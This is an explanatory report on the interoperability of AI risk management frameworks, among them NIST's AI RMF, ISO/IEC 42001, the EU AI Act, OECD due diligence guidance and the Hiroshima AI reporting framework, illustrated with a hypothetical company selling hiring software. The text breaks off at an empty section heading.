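# Interoperability of AI risk management frameworks as an international policy goal

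## What does it mean for AI risk management frameworks to be interoperable?

An AI risk management framework is a set of steps an organisation follows to find, assess, reduce and oversee the risks of its AI systems. Some frameworks are voluntary guidance, some are technical standards and some are part of a law. Many governments, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) say they want these frameworks to be interoperable, meaning that work an organisation does under one of them can be used under another. Interoperability varies greatly in how much of the work carries over and who has to accept it. The term can describe anything from two agencies agreeing on a glossary to a regulator accepting a foreign law in place of its own.

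Consider a company that sells one product, software that ranks job applicants, to employers in the United States, the European Union and Singapore.

In the United States, the rules that affect the company vary by city and state. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found no federal law governing AI systems such as large language models as of October 2025. New York City, however, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within a year of its use. Colorado and California add their own rules on 1 January 2027, though *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' rules. Colorado's law covers any tool whose output materially influences a hiring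 decision. The employer must tell applicants about the tool and, after a rejection, explain the part it played. California's rules cover only tools that substantially replace human judgement. If a recruiter understands the software's ranking, weighs it against other information and has authority to depart from it, the company's software probably falls under Colorado's law but not California's. Most of these duties fall on the employer, who will turn to the company for the audit and the paperwork.

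The EU's AI Act treats recruitment and selection as high-risk uses, as ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* explains. The company will have to run a risk management process for the product, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment (the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets a requirement). Amendments adopted this year delayed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

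In Singapore, the company can test its software with AI Verify, a voluntary government testing framework. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), AI Verify helps companies be more transparent about their AI systems. Ordinary employment and data protection law still applies.

Different AI risk management frameworks require much of the same work, such as describing what the software is for, testing it for bias, recording where the data came from and naming a person who is accountable for it.

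### Guidance, standard and law

The best-known voluntary guidance is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It applies to any sector and any use, and groups its advice under four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. *Map* covers the context of a particular system and what could go wrong in it; for the hiring software, that means asking who applies for these jobs and whom a bad ranking would hurt. *Measure* covers testing and tracking those risks, and *manage* covers deciding what to do about them. NIST issues no certificate for following the framework. The framework now carries a notice that a revision is in progress, after the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion,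 and to climate change. Anyone who has matched another document to the 2023 text will have to check the match again.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. The controls listed in AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) include an AI policy, a channel for reporting concerns, records of the data and people behind each system, and a process for assessing a system's impact. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation's management of AI meets the standard, but the certificate does not attest that, for example, its hiring software ranks people fairly.

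The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, regulates most systems lightly and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Unlike NIST's guidance, the Act is legally binding, and a company that ignores it faces fines and can lose access to the EU market. The Act also gives technical standards a legal role. A company that meets a standard the EU has designated for this purpose gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as meeting the corresponding part of the law unless someone shows otherwise.

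### Degrees of interoperability

Interoperability can take six forms, which from weakest to strongest are shared vocabulary, mapping between frameworks, reuse of evidence, recognition of assessments, recognition of rules, and harmonised rules. Each form saves companies some work but places some burden on regulators.

With a **shared vocabulary**, two authorities use words such as "bias" or "deployer" in the same sense, so a company can describe its product once. Each regulator gives up only the freedom to define terms by itself, but that can matter because definitions determine whom a rule covers. Colorado and California both regulate "automated decision-making technology" in hiring, but they differ on whether the same ranking software counts.

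A **mapping**, or crosswalk, lists which provisions of one framework correspond to which provisions of another. For example, NIST hosts a crosswalk, supplied by Microsoft, between its own framework and a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It matches the NIST item on deciding how much risk management an organisation needs with the standard's clauses on risk assessment and risk treatment. A mapping saves a company's compliance staff from searching for these matches, and it commits the regulator to nothing because it isn't binding. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page warns that listing a crosswalk does not imply that the agency endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. NIST's *Crosswalk of Concepts*, which compares the framework with Japan's guidelines for business, similarly states that differences may still exist where it records "No differences noted".

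**Reuse of evidence** goes further, because the company uses work done for one jurisdiction in another. It puts its New York bias audit into the technical file it keeps for the EU, and the European authority reads it. The company avoids running the same tests twice in two formats. The authority no longer insists on its own method or template, but it still assesses the evidence and can find that the audit tested the wrong groups, or too few applicants, and ask for more.

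Under **recognition of assessments**, the regulator accepts another body's finding that the product meets the regulator's own requirements. An assessor in Singapore could examine the hiring software against European rules, and a European authority would accept the result. The company avoids a second examination but must still meet both sets of rules. Because the regulator relies on an outside assessor instead of examining the product first itself, it needs a way to check the assessor's competence.

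**Recognition of rules** also spares the company from following a second rulebook. One authority accepts compliance with another's requirements as enough for its own purposes, either through a mutual agreement or through a one-sided finding called an equivalence decision. This is a large concession for a regulator. If the EU recognized Colorado's law on hiring tools, for example, applicants in Lyon ranked by imported software would have the protections that Colorado's legislators chose. If Colorado later weakened those protections, the applicants would have weaker protections too, until the EU withdrew its decision.

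With **harmonised rules**, the requirements are the same or nearly so, and the company designs its product once. Each regulator gives up the power to change the rules alone. The ranking is rough at this end, because two countries can adopt identical rules and still each require their own inspection and certificate.

The most important legal distinction is between reusing evidence and recognizing assessments. When evidence is reused, the regulator may consider foreign work but is free to disregard it, whereas recognition commits the regulator to accepting foreign assessments.

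### The direction of a mapping

The relation between two frameworks is often asymmetrical, even though crosswalks usually present them in side-by-side columns that make it look symmetrical. If framework A includes every requirement in framework B, a company that satisfies A also satisfies B, but the reverse holds only if their requirements are identical. More commonly, the frameworks overlap in part. A company that complies with one must then also meet the requirements found only in the other, and the number of these can be much larger for one framework than for the other.

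If the hiring company commissions the New York audit, for example, the results count towards NIST's *measure* function, which includes testing for harmful bias, but they don't cover security, privacy or most of the *govern* function. Suppose the company instead starts from NIST's framework and has its own engineers test for bias. That can be good practice under the framework, but it doesn't meet New York's requirement because the law requires an independent auditor.

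Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, propose a way to record such differences. Their NIST report covers cybersecurity and privacy documents, but its method does not depend on the subject. As they describe it, a plain crosswalk shows only that two items are related, and the reader still has to study both documents to learn how. A "supportive" mapping also shows the direction of the relationship, where item A supports item B if applying A helps to achieve B, in whole or in part. It can also specify whether A is one way among several of achieving B, an indispensable component of B, or a step that has to come before B. The New York audit would be one way among several of measuring bias under NIST's framework. The ISO/IEC 42001 rows quoted earlier pair clauses without any such label.

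An unofficial online lookup tool, *EU AI Act / NIST AI RMF / ISO 42001*, takes a simpler approach. It lists the Act's obligations and grades how well NIST's framework and ISO 42001 each cover them, with a separate grade for obligations that have no equivalent. This shows a company what it would still have to do under the Act, but it would be a poor guide for a European company that wanted to adopt NIST's framework.

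Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the US–Singapore crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other. To plan on that basis, a company needs to know which framework to adopt first and how many of the other's criteria it would still have to meet.

### Definitions in use

Onikepe (2024), in *Interoperability in AI Governance*, found no global consensus on what "interoperability" means, or on whether it should apply to risk frameworks, data, regulations or something else. Two definitions are especially useful to compare because they take opposite approaches.

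Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, distinguishes policy interoperability from institutional interoperability. Howell and Ifayemi's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* describes policy interoperability as how well the provisions of different frameworks align, often measured by whether complying with one makes it easier to comply with others. The paper places it on a spectrum from identical content, through frameworks that a company can satisfy together at extra cost, to direct contradictions. Institutional interoperability is how well the functions of public bodies align, and close alignment can let those bodies recognise each other's work.

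Policy interoperability therefore includes shared vocabulary, the overlap that a mapping records, some reuse of evidence and, at the far end of the spectrum, harmonised rules. Institutional interoperability includes recognition of assessments. Recognition of rules does not fit neatly into either category, because the spectrum measures how similar two texts are, whereas recognition depends on what an authority has agreed to accept. Regulators may recognise rules that are worded quite differently, or refuse to recognise rules that are worded much the same. Frameworks can also appear compatible because they lack detail. Howell and Ifayemi found no significant conflicts yet among the documentation requirements they compared, because the frameworks gave little detail about what the documents should contain.

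The Policy Network on AI, an open group under the UN's Internet Governance Forum, offers a much wider definition. The forum's *Strengthening multi-stakeholder approach to global AI governance* (2023) lists three factors: the substantive tools, measures and mechanisms that guide AI; the interactions among the many parties involved; and agreed ways to communicate and cooperate. The group's members agreed on this definition by consensus and did not derive it from a systematic survey. Shared vocabulary clearly fits the definition. Mappings and every form of recognition could count as "tools, measures and mechanisms", but the definition does not distinguish between them, so a jointly written glossary and a binding treaty would both qualify. The second factor, who takes part, does not fit on the scale of degrees. It reflects the group's fair concern that rich countries have written most of the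 frameworks, but it does not help the hiring company work out whether its audit will count.

Other authors distinguish less clearly between interoperability and harmonisation at the upper end of the scale. Faveri and colleagues treat overlap, similarity, harmonisation and interoperability as in effect one concept, a simpler set of rules. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, a United Nations University report by Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026), presents legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation. It also lists harmonisation among the main mechanisms for achieving legal interoperability, which is hard to reconcile with treating harmonisation as an alternative to it.

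### Why governments want it

Official statements of the goal tend to give little detail on how interoperable frameworks should be. In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, the EU and ten countries committed to interoperable governance frameworks, and later that year UN member states adopted a Global Digital Compact with similar language. The G7 countries linked the aim to innovation and to trust in digital economies. International bodies and researchers explain the practical case more fully, basing it on cost, trade and oversight.

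*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, warns that incompatible rules raise compliance costs and weaken governance. Howell and Ifayemi expect small firms to gain most from lower compliance costs because they are least able to absorb the expense. Business groups make the same argument within a single country. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, urged Colorado to promote interoperability with existing compliance regimes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

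The trade argument is that interoperability lowers the cost of entering new markets. If the hiring company can enter a second market without rebuilding its documentation, it is more likely to do so, which gives employers there more products to choose from. Faveri and colleagues add that consistent rules give companies fewer opportunities to seek out the most lenient jurisdiction.

Howell and Ifayemi argue that consistent documentation from developers helps oversight, because regulators and outside researchers can compare systems across borders and check them more easily against local law. They add that the common requirements have to be good, since governments could also converge on weak ones.

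These aims require different degrees of interoperability. Comparable oversight requires a shared vocabulary and documents in a common format, which regulators can adopt without giving up any decisions. The hiring company probably saves a lot of money only when a regulator accepts someone else's assessment, and the regulator then gives up a decision it may prefer to keep.

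## What did the OECD find that the frameworks have in common?

Every degree of interoperability is easier to reach if the frameworks already call for much the same work from companies. The OECD, which writes policy standards for governments but does not regulate companies, has spent several years checking whether they do. Its main comparison, *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (November 2023), concludes that all the frameworks it covers follow a "similar and sometimes functionally equivalent" risk management process, although some elements differ.

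That is a fairly modest claim. Functional equivalence means that two differently worded steps serve the same purpose, and the OECD applied the term to the process, meaning the stages of work and what each stage is for. Companies can go through the same stages and disagree about whether a product is fit to sell, and regulators can require the same stages but set different limits. The word "sometimes" also allows for steps that look alike but serve different purposes.

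The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability* describes a plan to compare the frameworks at two levels. The experts would first match each framework to a general four-step scheme, then compare concepts and terms in more detail and look for gaps. The frameworks were a mixture of guidance, technical standards and law from the standards bodies ISO and IEEE, NIST, the EU and its standards organisations, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD itself. The EU AI Act was still a draft in November 2023, so the finding predates the text that companies now have to follow.

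Caira (2023), in *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks*, took her examples of interoperability from the OECD's earlier work on privacy, where it meant that different privacy regimes could work together so that data could cross borders with consistent protection. On that model, each country keeps its own rules, and the task is to find what those rules already have in common.

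### The four steps

The general scheme comes from another report, the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI*, which reduces risk management to four steps: define, assess, treat and govern. The OECD drew these steps from NIST's framework, ISO 31000, its own due diligence guidance for companies and other sources. ISO 31000 is a general standard for managing any kind of risk in any organisation, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts it to AI.

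The table shows how the frameworks' steps correspond. The first three rows follow a 2026 OECD glossary, and the last applies the OECD's definition of *govern* to the other frameworks.

| Common step | NIST framework | ISO 31000 | OECD due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Map | Scope, context and criteria | Identify |
| Assess | Measure | Risk assessment | Assess and prioritise |
| Treat | Manage | Risk treatment | Cease, prevent and mitigate |
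| Govern | Govern | Leadership; monitoring and review; recording and reporting | Embed in policies; track; communicate |

In the **define** step, a company decides what the system is for, who has a stake in it and how it will judge the risks. The seller of hiring software from the previous section would write down which jobs the tool ranks people for and which ranking errors it considers serious. The OECD considers NIST's *map* function the most specific to AI, since it covers the system's purpose, its software and data, and its effects on individuals, groups and society. Due diligence starts more broadly, with the company looking across all its operations, products and business relationships for the places where harm is most likely. The seller would therefore also consider the firm it paid to label thousands of CVs.

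To **assess** a risk, the company works out how a harm could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. NIST calls this *measure*. Under OECD due diligence, the company also works out whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is linked to it only through a supplier or customer. According to the glossary, the scope of "assess" differs slightly between frameworks, and an assessment can even cover risks to the company itself.

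**Treating** a risk means preventing it, reducing it or stopping the activity behind it. The OECD judges NIST's *manage* function "generally consistent" with due diligence on this point, which seems a little generous because NIST's options include transferring or accepting a risk. Insurance against discrimination claims, for example, transfers a risk but does nothing for an applicant whom the software wrongly ranked last. Under OECD due diligence, a company that causes harm should stop causing it, and one only linked to the harm should use its influence over the business partner responsible.

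To **govern**, the company makes the other three steps part of how it runs. It builds a culture of risk management, reviews the process, keeps records, and consults and informs people about the results. Caira presented the comparison a few months before the paper came out and reported that most of the differences between frameworks were in this step.

The breadth of *govern* probably contributes to that. NIST puts governance in a separate function that runs through all the others, while ISO 31000 spreads the same work over several clauses and OECD due diligence spreads it over three steps. Even the OECD places some of this work inconsistently. Its 2026 glossary describes monitoring in NIST's framework as part of internal governance, but the corresponding table in the same publication lists two parts of *measure* for it.

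The 2023 finding is limited evidence that the frameworks are similar. The OECD built its four steps partly from NIST's framework, ISO 31000 and its own guidance, so those three were bound to fit. The result is more informative about frameworks the OECD did not draw on, but the steps are so general that even a restaurant's food hygiene plan would fit them, since the owner works out where food could become unsafe, judges how serious each hazard is, addresses it and keeps a log.

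Because the frameworks share steps, a company with a working process for one can probably keep it for the next and add to it. The shared steps also give governments a common outline for discussion. But they don't specify what a company has to find, how much risk is too much, or who checks, so a common process may not be enough if countries differ on those points.

### From four steps to six

The OECD planned from early on to turn its comparison into advice for companies. The result is *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026). OECD committees approved it in January, and it came out on 19 February at the India AI Impact Summit. According to the OECD, all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back it.

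The guidance is voluntary. It applies the OECD's existing guidelines for multinational enterprises to AI. Those guidelines set out what governments expect of companies on matters such as human rights, labour, the environment and consumer protection. Due diligence here means finding, preventing and answering for harm connected with a company's business. The OECD addresses three groups: suppliers of inputs such as data, chips and money; companies that build, deploy or operate AI systems; and companies in any industry that use them. The seller of the hiring software is in the second group, and the employers who buy it are in the third.

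The six steps are:

1. Embed responsible business conduct in policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate that harm.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide for remedy, or cooperate in it, where appropriate.

Most of these steps correspond to parts of the four-step 2023 scheme, in a different order. Step 2 combines *define* and *assess*, step 3 is *treat*, and steps 1, 4 and 5 together make up most of *govern*. Step 6 has no clear counterpart, because *treat* covers ceasing, preventing or mitigating harm but not remedying harm the system has already done to someone.

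The OECD begins each step with a table of related provisions in other frameworks. The tables cover about 20 frameworks, including the EU AI Act, NIST's framework, several ISO standards, Korea's AI Basic Act, Singapore's AI Verify, Japan's guidelines for business and the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, on which companies can report through an OECD-run questionnaire. Some entries are much more precise than others. The step 3 table cites individual paragraphs of the EU AI Act, while the Singapore entry for step 1 runs from item 1.1.1 to item 9.6.3, which covers most of the testing framework.

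The number of entries also varies by step. The table for step 1 has 18 rows and the table for step 6, which covers remedy, has seven. The OECD found that the frameworks do roughly the same thing when compared on four broad steps, but in the six-step comparison more than half of them have nothing listed for remedy.

The guidance ends with a glossary that lists OECD terms alongside those of other frameworks, then defines each one for use in the guidance. Some entries show agreement between the frameworks. The OECD notes that the EU AI Act, NIST's framework, the guide of the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN and the Council of Europe's AI convention all adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system, refer to it or differ from it only slightly. These frameworks therefore largely share the definition that determines whether they apply to a product.

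### One step, three frameworks

Step 2, identifying and assessing harm, shows what a company can learn from the tables. The OECD breaks the step into four tasks. The company scopes where risks may lie, examines the most significant ones in depth, works out how it is involved in each, and decides which to deal with first. Software that sorts CVs is one of the OECD's examples of a potentially high-risk use, so the hiring company would have to go well beyond the first task. It would look at test results, ask how recruiters will use the rankings, and consult workers' representatives and others the tool could affect.

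For the EU AI Act, the table lists Articles 9(2) and 55(1). Article 9(2) requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify, analyse and evaluate known and foreseeable risks. It will apply to the hiring company once the delayed duties take effect in December 2027. Article 55(1) applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which may include the developer of a language model inside a ranking tool but not the firm that sells the tool.

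The Korean entry lists Articles 32, 33 and 35 without describing them. Article 32 sets safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, so it would not cover most hiring software. Article 33 requires a company to check in advance whether its product is "high-impact", a category that includes hiring. Article 35 is the closest match to the OECD step because it covers assessing a product's effects on people's basic rights, but it only requires companies to make an effort to carry out such an assessment.

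The NIST entry lists Govern 1 and 4 and Map 1 to 5, which cover risk policies, a culture in which staff talk about risk, and the whole of the *map* function. It includes no part of *measure*, which is odd because the glossary treats *measure* as NIST's word for *assess*. Testing a ranking tool for bias belongs under Measure 2, which appears in none of the six tables. A company that used step 2 to find the relevant parts of NIST's framework would describe the risk of bias thoroughly but could miss the part about testing for it.

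Singapore's entries have a similar gap. For steps 2 and 3, the table cites AI Verify's checks on safety, security and robustness, but not its separate set on fairness.

So one OECD step corresponds to a binding duty in the EU, a duty to make an effort in Korea and voluntary advice in the United States. The company could use much of the same work for all three, since it needs only one description of the tool's purpose, one list of the people the tool affects and perhaps one set of bias tests. It would still have to work out which provisions apply to it, because the table doesn't sort them by type of company or legal force.

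The frameworks also differ in timing, which the table does not show. The OECD calls due diligence "a standard of improvement" and expects companies to address the most significant harms first rather than resolve every risk at once. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to meet all the requirements before it puts the product on the market. It cannot postpone dealing with a foreseeable risk to fundamental rights until after launch because another risk was more serious.

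Work done for the EU doesn't complete the OECD step either. Due diligence extends to harm that a company contributes to or is linked to through its business relationships. In one of the OECD's scenarios, a company buys a set of medical images from a supplier whose workers are psychologically harmed by labelling graphic pictures. The buyer did not cause that harm but is directly linked to it, and if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm. A risk file under Article 9 concerns the dangers of the AI system and would not normally cover harm to the people who labelled its data.

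### Whose risk is it?

A shared step can also hide a disagreement about what a company should assess. The glossary's entry on risk shows this best, because the formulas are almost the same. The EU AI Act combines the probability of harm with its severity. NIST combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. The OECD's guidelines refer to the likelihood of adverse impacts, which a company ranks by likelihood and severity.

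The frameworks differ over which consequences go into the formula. The OECD describes its own approach as outward-facing, meaning that it treats risk as adverse impacts on people, the environment and society. The EU AI Act is also outward-facing and counts harm to public interests and fundamental rights that EU law protects. NIST and ISO 31000 allow for consequences that are positive, negative or both, so a risk can also be an opportunity. ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on objectives, which in practice are usually those of the organisation doing the assessment.

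Suppose the hiring software ranks 100,000 applicants a year and unfairly ranks 1,000 older ones too low, and hardly any of them ever find out. An assessor following the OECD would consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how reversible it is. A thousand people may have lost the chance of a job, which is hard to put right once the employer has hired someone else. The company should treat this as a serious risk whether or not anybody sues.

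A different company could use ISO 31000 and make revenue and legal exposure its objectives. It would then weigh a small chance of a lawsuit against the value of a product that saves its customers time, and the software might seem worth the risk. The standard does not force this result, since a company can make fair treatment one of its objectives. NIST's framework makes the result less likely because its *map* function directs attention to the effects on individuals and society. Both companies could still truthfully say that they had carried out the common step *assess*.

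For a regulator reading foreign paperwork, differences in how the frameworks define "risk" matter more than differences in how they word the steps. A finding of "low risk" may mean that few people will suffer, or that the company is unlikely to lose money. The OECD uses the widest definition in its own guidance, taken from its guidelines for multinationals, but it cannot change the definitions in other frameworks.

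### What the tables do not give a company

The OECD warns that its table of related provisions "is not an equivalency framework", because the scope and nature of what other frameworks expect may vary. After finishing step 2, the hiring company therefore cannot cite the table's row for the EU AI Act as proof to a European authority that it has met Article 9(2). It gets no presumption of conformity and no partial credit. If the authority asks for its risk management file, the company has to show that the file meets the Act, and the OECD table is at most a guide to what the file should contain.

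Conversely, compliance with the EU AI Act does not prove that a company has carried out due diligence as the OECD understands it.

The OECD could hardly have promised more, because only the EU can decide what satisfies EU law, and only Korea can decide what satisfies Korean law. The tables are the simplest kind of mapping described in the previous section. They list items as related, without the labels that Scarfone and colleagues recommend.

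The OECD describes the benefit in two directions. In the executive summary, it says that companies that meaningfully apply the other frameworks can meet "many of the expectations" of OECD due diligence. On its blog, it says that its own guidance can help companies meet expectations from several sources and potentially avoid the substantial cost of refitting systems for each region. Both claims may be right, but the first is easier to accept, because due diligence is voluntary and broad, and a company that already manages its AI risks well will have done a good part of it. The second depends on what each regulator wants to see. A company would need to know how much of Article 9 it has covered after step 2 and what remains, and the tables give little help with that.

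An online tool could in principle fill that gap, and the OECD has planned one since at least July 2023, when Caira listed an interactive tool for comparing frameworks among the group's goals. Australia's national contact point (AusNCP) is the government office that promotes the OECD guidelines there. In 2026, its *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* announced that a tool to help companies understand AI risk and compare national frameworks with the guidance would launch in the week of 29 June to 3 July. The OECD itself said only that a navigation tool would arrive sometime in 2026, and that it would cover new frameworks as they appeared and give examples of how to apply the guidance.

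A comparison tool appeared that week, but it seems to be a different one. The OECD's *Global* (2026), a notice of 1 July, presents a mapping of due diligence policies in general, which governments have introduced to make businesses deal with social and environmental harm in their operations and supply chains. The Croatian National Contact Point for Responsible Business Conduct's *OECD Launches New Tool for Comparing Due Diligence Policies* (2026) explains that the tool compares 20 policies against the six steps. Users can filter by jurisdiction or type of policy, and see each policy's topics and whether it covers suppliers, customers or both. Neither description mentions AI.

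As of early December 2026, the OECD does not appear to have announced the AI tool, but the general one suggests what to expect. It lets a user see whether a policy addresses tracking results, for example, and how. The OECD warns that the mapping is not exhaustive and implies no legal assessment of the policies, much as it does for the AI tables. A similar tool for AI would be easier to search and update than a printed table, but the hiring company could not use it to find out whether its bias audit counts.

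### What OECD Watch thinks is missing

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that monitors how companies and governments apply the OECD guidelines, had commented on drafts of the guidance and had mixed views of the result. It welcomed the application of the six steps to AI, the inclusion of suppliers and users as well as developers, and the emphasis on involving affected people at every stage, but said the text "falls short of expectations" for three reasons.

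The OECD deliberately does not list the harms AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society, or illustrate them at length, and this has drawn complaint. Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the approach "risk-agnostic" because the OECD sets out a process that companies can use in different jurisdictions as the technology changes, and lets them decide which risks to prioritise.

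The OECD guidance lists high-risk uses taken from other frameworks, ranging from weapons development and critical infrastructure to exam scoring, mental health advice and border control. It also gives examples of harm, including data centres that drain local water supplies, a biased welfare system that cuts off thousands of families, and a warehouse operator that uses AI surveillance to identify and dismiss union organisers. But a company has to collect these from boxes and tables, and the list names uses rather than harms. OECD Watch is right that the guidance gives limited help to readers who don't already know what to look for.

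Leaving the harms open probably made the guidance easier to agree on, because governments differ about which harms belong in such a document. The White House, for example, listed topics for NIST to remove from its framework. But it also makes the OECD's common reference point least useful for deciding which harms to cover, one of the matters on which frameworks differ most.

OECD Watch also objects that the guidance does not single out governments as users of AI, and as possible abusers of it under repressive regimes. The OECD does address this briefly. Where local law conflicts with international standards, it advises companies to encourage governments to meet their human rights obligations, avoid contributing to the use of AI against peaceful protest, and consider staying out of places where they cannot respect human rights. The scoping advice also mentions police and intelligence agencies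 as types of user that can affect the level of risk. OECD Watch wanted a plain statement that selling AI to governments is a risk in itself, which the guidance does not contain.

The third criticism is the most relevant to interoperability. OECD Watch says that the guidance implies but doesn't spell out the gaps in parallel laws and standards, particularly on stakeholder engagement and remedy. This is slightly too harsh, because the OECD states in its executive summary that existing frameworks deal with both subjects less comprehensively and that its own approach closes some of the gaps. But it doesn't name any framework or describe any particular gap.

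The OECD's table for step 6 partly shows which frameworks cover remedy. It lists the EU's Digital Services Act and corporate due diligence directive, the UN's principles on business and human rights, and Singapore's AI Verify. It omits the EU AI Act, Korea's AI Basic Act, NIST's framework and the ISO standards. A framework missing from the table may have nothing on remedy, may have something weaker, or may be listed under another step. For example, the OECD lists the provisions on access to remedies in the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems under step 3. The EU AI Act lets people complain to an authority and, for some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, ask for an explanation, but it does not make the company restore what the person lost.

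The OECD's guidance has no table for stakeholder engagement because the OECD treats engagement as part of every step. So a company cannot tell from the guidance which laws require it to consult the people its product affects and which let it decide.

Because of these omissions, the hiring company could follow NIST's framework, certify its management system under ISO/IEC 42001 and prepare for the EU AI Act, and still have no procedure for an applicant whom its software wrongly rejected. Under step 6, the OECD would expect it to have one if it had caused or contributed to the harm. The options include restoring the person to the position they would have had, compensation, an apology, and changes to the system to prevent the error from recurring. Naming the frameworks that leave this out would have made the guidance more useful to the company than adding another row of matching provisions.

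## Can one public report serve several regimes?

A company using the OECD's tables must work out for itself which of its documents suit which rules. Under another OECD scheme, the HAIP reporting framework, a company answers one set of questions about how it manages AI risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework is named after the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023.

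Some companies hope that regulators in several countries will give weight to one such report. Salesforce, a business software company that helped shape the current version, wrote in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a post on the OECD's blog, that the process ensures a company's safety commitments in San Francisco "carry weight in Tokyo and Brussels". That is a hope, since the scheme does not oblige regulators to give a report any weight.

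### The code and the first version

The G7's code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems lists 11 voluntary actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and developing technical standards. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the 2023 package that contains the code as the first of its kind that G7 leaders agreed on.

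A voluntary code is of little use to outsiders if they cannot tell whether anyone follows it. In March 2024, G7 ministers therefore promised to monitor how organisations applied the code and asked the OECD to develop a way to do so. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes a trial with 20 organisations from 10 countries. The reporting framework opened in February 2025, when the OECD (2025) said that companies could for the first time provide "comparable information" on how they manage AI risk.

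The first version had 39 questions, most of them open, with no page limit. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States, and the rest from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees. The OECD counted 25 reports for 2025.

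### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted more small companies to take part, and the questions are now simpler and more structured. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* puts the time needed to answer them at about three to four hours.

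The OECD's new questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 numbered questions and about 40 lettered follow-ups. Respondents first choose one or more roles. The company that sells hiring software would report as an application developer, and the employers who buy it could report as deployers. The OECD marks each question with the roles it is meant for, so the software company could reasonably leave the question on sources of training data to the developer of the model it uses.

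Many questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. Under question 2, a company can tick up to 17 named practices for finding risks, from internal red teaming, in which staff attack their own system to find its weaknesses, to assessments of the system's impact on fundamental rights. The hiring company could tick the rights assessment if it had done one, and describe its New York bias audit in the text. Other questions cover who can approve a release, how the company handles incidents and which outside frameworks it uses. The listed frameworks include NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD's due diligence guidance.

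The OECD also added questions about AI agents, systems that plan and act with some independence, for instance by using other software. Two more additions cover testing systems in several languages and publishing statistics about how people use AI. Both come from voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the New Delhi summit.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to report by the launch, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. The OECD accepts reports at any time, but those submitted by 15 January 2027 will feed into its next full analysis.

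### Who may report, and who checks

The OECD defines an advanced AI system so broadly that software for ranking CVs easily qualifies, but the rules on location are stricter. Under the first version's rules, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The pilot for version 2.0 kept a similar condition. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose companies could not report under the first version.

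The OECD checks that the organisation is based in an eligible place, has answered every question, and has provided working links. It "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. None of the changes the OECD announced for version 2.0 adds a check on substance.

The OECD may remove from its public list an organisation found to have reported inaccurately or acted against its report. But the OECD doesn't verify the answers, so a customer, a journalist, an employee or a regulator with its own powers will usually have to notice the problem first.

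### How much of the questionnaire EU rules already cover

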